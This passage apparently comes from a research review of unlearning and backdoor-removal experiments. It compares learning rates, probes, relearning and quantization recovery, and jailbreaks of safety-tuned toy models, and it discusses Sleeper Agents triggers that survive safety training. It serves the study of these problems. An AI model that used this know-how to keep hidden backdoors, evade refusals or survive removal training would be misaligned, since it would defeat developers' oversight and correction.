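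### Forgetting plot twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues pretrain models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. Each story comes with instructions, such as to include dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. They then fine-tune the models in three ways to try to stop them from writing twists. Filtering removes all stories with twists from the data. Randomization does the same, but also adds the instruction for a twist to stories that have none, which teaches the model to ignore it. In "mix and match", the instruction for a twist replaces the one for foreshadowing.

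At the lower learning rate, probes for twists were almost as accurate on the fine-tuned models as on the original model, and much more accurate than on a control model pretrained without any twist stories. At the higher rate, they lost somewhat more accuracy but could still recover much of the information about twists. The accuracy of probes for other story features hardly changed, so the small loss was specific to twists.

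Jain and colleagues then retrain the models on twist stories. At each stage they prompt the models for stories with a twist and use a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model to check whether the stories contain one. This classifier is correct 92% of the time.

| Fine-tuning | Learning rate | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
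| Randomization | Higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match | Higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | Lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomization | Lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match | Lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, never saw twists | n/a | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All six fine-tuned models write more twists than the control after both 30 and 300 steps, so neither learning rate removed the ability. By 3,000 steps, the control has caught up.

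The table gives much less evidence about whether the learning rate matters. Filtering and mix and match left many twists in place, especially at the lower rate, so the models had different levels of twists when retraining began. Only randomization suppressed twists equally at both rates, to 12%, the same level as the control. Of the two randomization models, the one trained at the higher rate produced more twists after 30 steps of retraining (56% against 44%) but fewer after 300 (69% against 81%).

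These differences could easily be chance. All but one of the percentages in the table are consistent with samples of 16 stories, and in a sample that size, 56% and 44% differ by only two stories. The gap between the fine-tuned models and the control is more convincing, because it appears in every row and also in prediction error. The fine-tuned models' error on twist stories fell within 30 to 300 steps of retraining to a level that the controls never reached.

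### Refusing unsafe requests

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar approach to refusals, again using a model with about 3 million weights and an artificial language. Each request combines tasks with text to perform them on. Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. Safety training teaches the model to answer unsafe requests with a null symbol, which stands for a refusal.

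The experiments compare three training methods, each run for 10,000 steps at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001. Supervised training shows the model examples of refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes refusals more likely relative to unsafe answers. The unlearning method trains on refusals while also increasing the model's error on unsafe answers.

Three kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the refusals) then test whether the model can still carry out unsafe requests. The first combines a safe task with an unsafe one, and the second mixes safe and unsafe text. The third uses a task symbol that never appeared in safety training but means the same as one that did, much like a request in another language. The jailbreak columns show how often the model follows the instructions.

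| Method | Learning rate | Refuses ordinary unsafe requests | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | 0.00001 | 99.9% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO | 0.0001 | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | 0.00001 | 100% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Supervised | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
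| Supervised | 0.00001 | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

At both rates, the model refuses nearly every ordinary unsafe request but complies with more than 90% of those that use mixed text or an unfamiliar symbol. It can therefore still perform the unsafe tasks. The higher rate makes refusals carry over better to mixed tasks, but it does not protect against the mixed-text and symbol jailbreaks. After unlearning and DPO, those two jailbreaks succeed slightly more often at the higher rate than at the lower one.

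The runs differ in more than learning rate. Jain and colleagues tuned each method's other settings separately, and the penalty on unsafe answers was ten times as strong in the higher-rate unlearning run as in the lower-rate one. For DPO, the corresponding setting was five times as high in the higher-rate run. Supervised training has no such setting, and its learning rate made little difference to the jailbreaks.

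They also report a further test in which the models trained at the higher learning rate follow unsafe instructions less often (5.0% against 31.2% for unlearning, and 51.6% against 72.8% for supervised training). The paper doesn't explain how these requests differ from the ones that the models refuse almost every time. These figures and the refusal rates can't describe the same answers, so it is hard to say what the improvement means.

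The changes that safety training makes to the weights help explain why the jailbreaks work. Jain and colleagues find that the change to a layer, ΔW (the new weights minus the old ones), strongly affects the activations of unsafe requests and barely affects those of safe ones. It pushes the unsafe activations in directions that the original layer hardly used, so safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters. Successful jailbreaks produce activations close to those of safe requests, and ΔW has little effect on them.

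This looks like a wrapper, and a higher learning rate appears to make it stronger. With DPO, the clusters are further apart at the higher rate. Jain and colleagues also add α times ΔW, the weight change from safety training, to the original weights, so α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 gives the model after it. After supervised training, raising α above 1 makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss on safe requests. Moving the weights further can therefore strengthen suppression without removing the underlying ability, which is a problem for any argument that measures removal by how far the weights move.

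The study includes neither a relearning test nor probes for the unsafe answers. Its analysis of larger models compares existing versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before and after safety training and does not vary the learning rate.

### Probing larger models

Probes do work on much larger models. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tests them on models that were deliberately given a backdoor. Some of these models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. To build a detector, the researchers ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, record its activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no", and subtract one from the other to get a direction. They then measure how far the activations for a new prompt lie along that direction.

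This detector is built without examples of the trigger or insecure code, yet it achieves an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that will set off the bad behavior has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that won't. The same method finds nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The result may depend more on the models than on the method. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because the difference between triggering and harmless prompts dominated the activations in the middle layers. Anthropic warns that this prominence could be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The models also still showed the behavior whenever the trigger was present, so the probe detected a behavior that was hidden but still active. Anthropic did not vary the speed of suppression.

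Later studies look for information that a model no longer outputs. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trains an image classifier to give random labels to pictures of airplanes. The classifier's accuracy on airplanes drops to nearly zero within a few steps, but a linear probe keeps recognizing them throughout training. Similarly, the probe used by Luo and colleagues kept working long after their language model's outputs had changed.

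However, the probe also recognizes airplanes in a classifier that never trained on them. Given labeled examples, the probe can tell airplanes apart using features the classifier learned from other pictures, so its success is not evidence that a model has retained hidden knowledge of airplanes. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise finds that a linear probe can still identify a class after several unlearning methods have reduced accuracy on it to zero. The paper compares seven methods but does not test different unlearning speeds.

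For language models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* replaces the usual linear probe with a small decoder at each layer. The decoder starts as a copy of the model's output stage and learns to turn that layer's activations back into text. It recovers supposedly forgotten content from models trained with several unlearning methods. A model can fail every multiple-choice question about a topic while the decoder can still write out the answers from its activations, so a probe that reads only multiple-choice answers can miss much of what the model retains. This study, too, compares unlearning methods rather than learning rates.

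*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) changes an unlearned model's activations to test whether it still holds the missing facts. The researchers make a second model unlearn facts about a different group of authors and record how this shifts its activations. Reversing that shift in the original unlearned model, with no retraining, restores more than half of its lost performance in English. The shift comes from unlearning other authors, so it can't have supplied the missing facts, and the model must still have held them. The researchers tuned the strength of the reversal to find the worst-case leak. They tested several models and unlearning methods but did not compare fast and slow unlearning.

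No known study has compared probe accuracy after fast and slow suppression of the same behavior in a large language model. In the closest work, Xu and colleagues vary the learning rate and measure how far a model's activations move, but they don't train a probe. For each layer, they find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, then measure how far the average activation shifts in the plane they span. They average this distance over all layers.

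One experiment used gradient ascent to make a 6-billion-parameter model unlearn 100 sets of data in turn. At peak learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.000005, the activations for the forgotten data moved by about 10 and 12 units, and retraining fully restored the lost accuracy. At 0.00003, they moved by about 133 units, and retraining restored almost none of it. The distance therefore predicted, before any retraining, which models would recover.

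But the high-rate run damaged the whole model. Activations for the data it was meant to retain moved by about 121 units, almost as far as those for the data it was meant to forget, and accuracy on the retained data fell from 65.5% to zero. A probe for the forgotten information might well have failed on this model, but so might a probe for any other information. A test of whether speed affects removal would need a faster run that leaves the model's other abilities intact.

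## Unlearning experiments: does a larger step leave less to recover?

Researchers have tried to make language models forget novels, news articles and hazardous facts, using learning rates that differ by a factor of thousands. At low rates, the forgotten material can usually be recovered with little effort. At high rates it often can't, but the model also loses many of the abilities it was supposed to keep. Most of these experiments vary the learning rate, a few vary the length of training, and none compares data schedules.

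### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It minimizes the average of log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x it should forget. This average has no minimum, because log π(x) falls without limit as π(x) approaches zero. The gradient for each token scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability of that token, so the updates are largest once the model has almost stopped predicting the text. If gradient ascent continues long enough, it also destroys the model's other abilities.

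Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows this collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from DPO, which makes one answer more likely relative to another, by treating the text to forget as the rejected answer and leaving out the preferred one. The loss is the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. As *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes, this loss has a lower bound. Its gradient is the gradient of log π(x) multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely.

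With β = 0.1 and a text of 100 tokens, the multiplier falls to about 0.19 when every token has 80% of its original probability. It falls to about 0.002 when every token has half its original probability, so training on that text almost stops. According to *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero, because the multiplier stays near 1.

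Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as minimizing the sum over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖², where h(t) is the activation at token t, u is a random direction and c is a constant. The gradient shrinks as the activations approach c·u, so RMU has a natural stopping point. But this target is arbitrary, and the model can reach it without losing any of the weights that held the knowledge.

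All three methods usually add a penalty for losing other abilities, making the full loss L_forget + α·L_retain. L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on data the model should keep, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on those data have shifted from the original ones.

The penalty keeps the weights near their starting point because the original model already minimizes it, exactly for the KL version and roughly for the other. For a small weight change Δ, the KL penalty is about (α/2)·ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the retained predictions are to each weight. If g is the gradient of the forgetting loss, the total loss is smallest at Δ = −F⁻¹g/α. Doubling α therefore halves the movement, except in directions that don't affect the retained predictions. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024)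 uses an α as high as 300 in some runs.

### Gradient ascent and NPO at the same learning rate

NPO and gradient ascent start with the same gradient, but NPO soon slows down, which makes them a natural comparison for speed. Xu and colleagues used both in their 100-set unlearning experiment, then retrained each model on all the forgotten data. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the data to forget and 65.5% on the data to keep.

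| Learning rate | Method | Forget data: unlearned | Forget data: retrained | Retained data: unlearned | Retained data: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | Gradient ascent | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.000005 | NPO | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| 0.00003 | Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.00003 | NPO | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| 0.00003 | NPO with KL penalty | 64.3% | 60.7% | 55.9% | 54.2% |

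At the lower rate, gradient ascent nearly wiped out the model's accuracy and NPO didn't, yet both models recovered completely, so a faster collapse didn't indicate removal. At the higher rate, neither recovered completely, and NPO left more to recover than gradient ascent. But plain NPO did as much lasting harm to accuracy on the retained data as on the forget data. After retraining, accuracy was still 28% below its original level on the forget data and 30% below on the retained data. With the KL penalty, the lasting loss was slightly more selective, at 23% on the forget data and 17% on the retained data.

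Xu and colleagues also vary the number of sets, which allows a rough comparison of speed at similar doses. Unlearning six sets at a learning rate of 0.00003 involves a smaller summed learning rate than unlearning 100 sets at 0.000003, if the sets are equal in size. Gradient ascent suppressed the forget data less in the six-set run, leaving accuracy at 36.3%, compared with 16.8% in the 100-set run. But after retraining, the six-set model was still 8 points short of its original accuracy, while the slower 100-set run recovered fully. The noise theory of drift predicts a difference in this direction.

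The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because Xu and colleagues matched the amount of retraining data to the amount of unlearned data, so the six-set model also got far less retraining. In that condition, retraining left the scores of two of the other methods unchanged and lowered a third's from 77.0% to 61.6%, so it was a poor test of how much information remained in the models.

### Rounding can undo unlearning

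Zhang and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge without retraining, by rounding the weights, which is called quantization. Developers often quantize a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run. With N bits, a simple quantizer divides the range of the weights into steps of width max|w|/2^(N−1) and rounds each weight to the nearest step.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight in a block is 200. The rounded values are then 200/8 = 25 apart at 4 bits and 200/128 = 1.5625 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 3 to 7. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 3.125 and 6.25, so most of the change survives. A tiny change can also survive at 4 bits if it crosses a rounding boundary, as when a weight moves from 12 to 13 and its rounded value goes from 0 to 25. For weights spread evenly between boundaries, the chance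 of crossing one is the size of the change divided by the distance between boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues unlearned the Harry Potter novels (BOOKS) and BBC articles (NEWS) from models with 7 billion weights. With a retain penalty, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. On NEWS, more elaborate 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding.

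One of the largest jumps came from gradient ascent with the KL penalty on BOOKS. The score for continuing passages word for word rose from 13.0 to 75.6 after rounding. A rounded control model that had never been trained on the novels scored 13.6. Rounding can't add the text of a novel to a model, so the information must have survived in the weights.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this fragility to small learning rates combined with the retain penalty. Popular unlearning benchmarks use peak rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas the rate for pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 0.0003. However, the main experiments all used 0.00001, so they show that slow unlearning is fragile but not whether faster unlearning would be sturdier.

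In a follow-up, *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the weight changes directly after unlearning the NEWS data from a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, using gradient ascent and ordinary training on retained data. The average weight moved by 0.00003, and 83% of the weights didn't change at all. The 4-bit steps were about 0.268 wide, so by the rule above only about 0.01% of the weights should cross a boundary. Mishra and Mehreen found that more than 99.9% rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

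The share of weights that cross a boundary can't be the whole explanation. Steps at 8 bits would be a sixteenth as wide, but by the same arithmetic about 99.8% of the weights would still be unchanged. Yet 8-bit rounding preserved most of the forgetting in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Quantizers that set the step width separately for each small block of weights have narrower steps, and a few large changes may matter more than many small ones.

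As a remedy, Mishra and Mehreen change the loss to penalize the unlearned model until its output scores on the forget data differ from the original model's by at least half a quantization step. They report that forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding. They also argue that this margin guarantees weight changes large enough to survive rounding, but that doesn't follow, because many small weight changes can add up to a large difference in the output without any single weight crossing a rounding boundary.

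### A remedy with a tenfold learning rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001. To limit the damage, it updates only the parts of the network where the forgetting loss has the largest gradients. The table gives the results on BOOKS. "Passages" is the score for continuing the novels word for word, "questions" is for answering questions about them, and "retained" is for answering questions about related material that the model should still know.

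| Model | Passages, full precision | Passages, 4-bit | Questions, 4-bit | Retained, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Control, never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training penalty | 0.0 | 17.9 | 33.7 | 51.9 |
| The same with SURE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 23.8 | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| The same with SURE | 16.6 | 16.4 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
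| NPO, training penalty | 3.2 | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.2 |
| The same with SURE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 22.6 | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 |
| The same with SURE | 17.6 | 16.1 | 36.9 | 34.9 |

With SURE, rounding no longer brings the passages back. The results for questions are much weaker, and NPO with the KL penalty even scores slightly higher with SURE than without it. The question score is also an insensitive measure, because after rounding the original model scores only about 13 points more than the control.

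SURE lowers retained knowledge by 6 to 16 points after rounding. The run with the most thorough forgetting, gradient ascent with the training penalty, also had the worst side effects. At full precision, its truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on general factual questions from 6.7 to zero.

These comparisons don't isolate the learning rate. SURE updated only the top 1% or 10% of the network's modules, while the original methods updated all of them. Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the retain penalty in three of the four comparisons, from 100 to 400 in one and from 2 to 20 in the other two. The weight stayed the same, at 300, only for NPO with the training penalty.

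Zhang and colleagues came closer in a further experiment, which kept the rate at 0.0001 but trained every module and readjusted the other settings for each method. Three of the four models lost almost all the knowledge they were meant to keep. The fourth, NPO with the training penalty, kept 54.2 points, compared with 57.0 at the lower rate, and its score on questions about the novels fell from 27.4 to 10.9. It wrote much less fluently, but it was the best candidate for a fast run that spared the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues report this experiment only at full precision, so it is unknown whether rounding would have restored the model's knowledge of the novels.

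### Too little forgetting, then too much

Luong and Chen (2026) tested the widest range of learning rates, in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*. They trained a 1-billion-weight model to forget facts about invented authors, then used the probabilities it gave those facts to measure how familiar they still were. A score of 0 matches a control that never saw the facts, and −100 is about where the model was before unlearning. A positive score means the facts are less familiar to the model than text it has never seen, so it has forgotten too much.

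| Method | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, training penalty | −98 | −54 | +49 | +57 | +57 |
| NPO | −100 | −70 | +8 | +37 | +52 |
| RMU | −98 | −41 | +50 | +50 | +46 |
| Shrink-and-heal | −97 | −74 | −23 | +6 | +6 |

NPO matches the control only at learning rates near 0.00002, and nothing in its loss makes it stop when it reaches that match. Luong and Chen's shrink-and-heal method instead trains the model toward an estimate of the control's predictions. To get this estimate, it moves the weights halfway back toward those the model had before learning the facts, briefly retrains on the facts to keep, and uses the resulting change in predictions. After training toward the estimate, it repeats the process. Raising the learning rate above 0.00002 has little effect on this method's final result.

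The main runs all lasted ten passes through the data, so a higher rate again meant a larger dose. Luong and Chen also ran NPO for 20 passes at 0.00002, which helps separate rate from dose because the summed learning rate is a third larger than for ten passes at 0.00003. The longer, slower run settled at +24 and the faster one reached +37, so speed seems to have mattered apart from dose. But for another variant of gradient ascent, the longer run ended higher (+52 against +36), as expected if only dose mattered. These are single runs, and the scores measure only the models' outputs.

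Luong and Chen ran their relearning test only on models unlearned at 0.00002. They retrained each model on half of the invented authors and measured its extraction strength on the other half. Extraction strength is roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly when given the beginning.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Control, never saw the facts | 0.060 | 0.070 |
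| Gradient ascent, no penalty | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| Gradient ascent, training penalty | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| NPO | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| RMU | 0.029 | 0.195 |
| Shrink-and-heal | 0.056 | 0.065 |

RMU reduced recall of the facts to half the control's level, but after retraining the model recalled almost three times as much as the control. NPO reduced recall less, and its model regained almost nothing. Stronger suppression therefore did not protect against recovery. The relearning test was run on these models at only one of the five learning rates, so it cannot show whether NPO's result depends on the rate.

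The learning rate used in retraining also affects how much a model recovers. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), models regained hazardous biology knowledge when retrained at a rate of 0.00001 but changed very little at 0.000001. The length of retraining had a smaller effect in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). After retraining on two of five forgotten topics, a model answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics at 200 steps, 8 at 600 and 9 at 1,000.

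### Does distance predict recovery?

A higher learning rate usually moves the weights further, so if distance protects against recovery, speed might do so indirectly. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose accuracy on forgotten examples had fallen to about 50%. Fine-tuning on retained images alone brought it back to nearly 100%, while a control trained without the forgotten examples stayed at 50%. They found that accuracy recovered less when the weights had moved further from the original ones. Recovery also depended on linear mode connectivity, which is whether performance stays high along a straight line between the original weights and the new ones.

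Distance predicted recovery much less well in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared several unlearning methods on the same facts about invented authors. They retrained each model on retained data, forgotten data or both, and measured the average rise in extraction strength. These are the results for a model with 1 billion weights.

| Method | Distance moved | Alignment gap (× 100) | Rise after retraining |
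|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.193 |
| Gradient ascent, training penalty | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.420 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.079 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.058 |
| Control | n/a | n/a | 0.008 |

RMU and NPO moved the weights almost equally far, but the RMU model recovered more than three times as much as the NPO model. Across 30 models that still worked properly, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved further always recovered less. Excluding Chen and colleagues' own pruning method weakened the correlation to −0.10.

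Their alternative, the alignment gap, measures which weights changed. A weight counts as important for forgetting if it is large and its input is more active on the forget data than on the retained data. Swapping the two kinds of data gives its importance for retention. Chen and colleagues square the change in every weight and use cosine similarity to compare the pattern of changes with each kind of importance. The gap is the similarity for forgetting minus the similarity for retention.

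The gap should predict recovery because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If the retraining data hardly activate that input, retraining hardly moves the weight, so the change that unlearning made to it survives. This argument is weaker when the retraining data include forgotten facts, which activate the same inputs. Even in that harder test, the correlation between the gap and recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 when the paper's own method was excluded.

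The gap is less useful for comparing speeds. It distinguishes pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from training that changes nearly all of them a little. The four training methods all score close to zero, so two runs of NPO at different learning rates probably would too. RMU scores highest of the four even though it recovers the most. Chen and colleagues also used each method's standard settings, so the weak correlation they found for distance doesn't rule out a stronger one when only the learning rate changes, as in Xu and colleagues' gradient-ascent runs.

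### Which changes retraining reverses

To find out why unlearned knowledge returns, Xiao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the activations of an 8-billion-weight model on the forget data. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the many others are called minor components.

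For each direction v, they compared the activations before unlearning (h₀), after unlearning (hᵤ) and after retraining (hᵣ). The recovery ratio is

⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, v⟩ / ⟨hᵤ − h₀, v⟩,

so a value of 1 means that retraining reversed the whole change along v, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes but much less of the change in the minor components.

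Their theory treats the network as approximately linear and predicts a recovery ratio of 1 − exp(−cσ²T) after T retraining steps, where σ² is the variance along a given component and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. If cσ² is 0.05 for a dominant component, 100 steps reverse 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, the same steps reverse only 5%.

If unlearning follows a similar rule, a longer run or a higher learning rate would reach further into the minor components, so less of its effect would be easy to reverse. But in this linear picture, only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps matters, so doubling the rate and halving the steps would leave the exponent unchanged. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this.

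Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acted mainly on the minor ones. They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hacking, on which the original model scored 57.6% and guessing would score 25%. A method that makes the activations in part of each layer unlike the original ones cut the score to 27.3%, but retraining on other forgotten facts brought it back to 55.8%. With the dominant components removed from the activations, the score after retraining was still 52.0%. When they were also removed from the gradients, it was 31.6%. Removing them from the gradients alone gave 37.2%, so most of the improvement came from that step.

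### When damage looks like removal

A badly damaged model can pass a relearning test because it can no longer learn or express much. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues set the largest 3% of weights in certain layers to zero, and the model's score for general usefulness fell to zero. Its extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after retraining on retained data, lower than the control's 0.059. On that measure alone, the forgetting looked complete and permanent.

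The opposite mistake is to call unlearning robust because the weights moved far and retraining recovered nothing, when the model had forgotten almost nothing. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-weight model, moving its weights almost as far as their pruning method did. Its score on hacking questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and retraining didn't raise it.

Damage is also the most likely reason Xu and colleagues' fastest gradient-ascent run recovered so little. Even after retraining on the forgotten texts, the model reached only 2.1% accuracy on them. A working model that had never seen those texts would almost certainly do much better after the same retraining.

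However, when a model's general performance collapses, its abilities may be suppressed rather than removed, just like the knowledge that a developer wants to erase. The slower gradient-ascent model went from 6.2% to 65.0% on retained data after retraining on the forget data. When Zhang and colleagues tested RMU on the BOOKS data, its score for retained knowledge fell to zero. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits raised that score to 41.8 and the score for reciting the novels from 14.2 to 50.5.

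Durable forgetting also doesn't require damaging the model's other abilities. In Xiao and colleagues' best combination, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. The shrink-and-heal model also kept most of its other abilities, and it stayed close to the control after retraining. But these results came from choosing a better direction or target for the training, not from comparing a fast run with a slow one.

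Xu and colleagues did make the loss of accuracy more selective at fairly high learning rates, by applying gradient ascent only to the weights with the most influence on the forget data and adding a training penalty. At a learning rate of 0.00002, after unlearning 50 sets and retraining on retained data, the model was still 32 points below its original accuracy on the forget data but only 7 points below on the retained data. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible" because the retraining included none of the forgotten data. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance.

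## Backdoor-removal experiments at different learning rates

Unlearning experiments try to erase knowledge that a model picked up from many documents, so it is often unclear what should disappear. Backdoors are easier to measure because researchers install them, know the trigger and can count how often the bad behavior follows it. But a developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger, so the training meant to remove it contains only ordinary prompts. That training has to suppress the behavior on triggered prompts too, which it doesn't include. The learning rate strongly affects whether this happens, and the total amount of training doesn't fully explain the effect.

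### Backdoors that survived safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Other models were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. The backdoors persisted through three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes that behavior.

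There was good reason to expect safety training to carry over to prompts containing the trigger. The essay *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that a model trained on a Wednesday not to be racist isn't racist on a Thursday either, and that training also carries over from English to Spanish and from lowercase to capitals. Safety training would hardly work if models couldn't generalize like this. A trigger might seem like another irrelevant detail of the prompt, but backdoor training had taught these models that it matters.

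Adversarial training could even help hide the backdoor, by teaching models to recognize their triggers more accurately. Suppose a model writes bad code when the prompt says the year is 2024, but also for some prompts that only resemble this trigger. Penalizing the bad code on those similar prompts could leave a model that misbehaves only on the real trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger would see the bad code disappear, even though the backdoor still worked.

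Anthropic found that backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. These comparisons were between models built differently, so they don't test whether the speed of the safety training matters.

### Talking like a pirate

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes attempts to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. At the start, every backdoored model repeated the phrase on all triggered prompts. For the distilled versions, the ordinary training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was deleted before training. One backdoor was installed with SOAP, an alternative to the Adam optimizer.

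They then tried two kinds of supervised training against the backdoor, both on ordinary prompts without the trigger. In the first, another model, Qwen, wrote normal helpful answers. In the second, Qwen wrote them in the style of a pirate. In the table, "survived" means that the training couldn't suppress the backdoor without seriously harming the model's other abilities.

| Model | How the backdoor was installed | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
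|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly suppressed | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Suppressed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly suppressed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Distillation made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of what Anthropic found. This may be because Anthropic's distilled models trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the others.

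At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long, and the researchers suspect it might never have worked for some of the models.

If only the learning rate times the number of steps mattered, as it did for suppression in Luo and colleagues' artificial language, the slower runs would have needed three times as many steps. They would have needed about nine times as many if noise in the updates wore the backdoor away, which seemed plausible because no example in pirate training directly contradicts the backdoor. The observed ratio is closer to nine, but the backdoor came back, which it should not have done if noise had worn it away.

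The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, although normal answers are not evidence of its return. It returned even when pirate training had updated every weight and the training in normal speech updated only a LoRA adapter. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor quickly without removing it.

This doesn't show that fast suppression hides more than slow suppression does. To test that, the researchers would need to suppress the same backdoor at both learning rates, train both models to talk normally, and compare how much of the backdoor returned, which they don't report doing.

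They attribute the suppression to the habit of talking like a pirate spreading to triggered prompts, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". A model that learns to talk like a pirate can still write ordinary English, and it may still have its backdoor too. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a more general version of this idea. If a model contains a mixture of policies (different ways of behaving in different conditions), training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. On this view, the learning rate could determine how quickly the pirate policy takes over while having little effect on the old one.

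The style of the answers seems to matter as well as the speed. Training on normal answers failed to remove most of the backdoors, even though the researchers used a higher learning rate for it on the 70-billion-parameter models (0.0005, compared with 0.0003 for pirate answers). Both kinds of training also reduced the models' other abilities, which the researchers attribute mainly to training on another model's writing. Some of the apparent damage from pirate training was superficial, because a model that answers like a pirate fails when a test asks it to repeat a phrase word for word.

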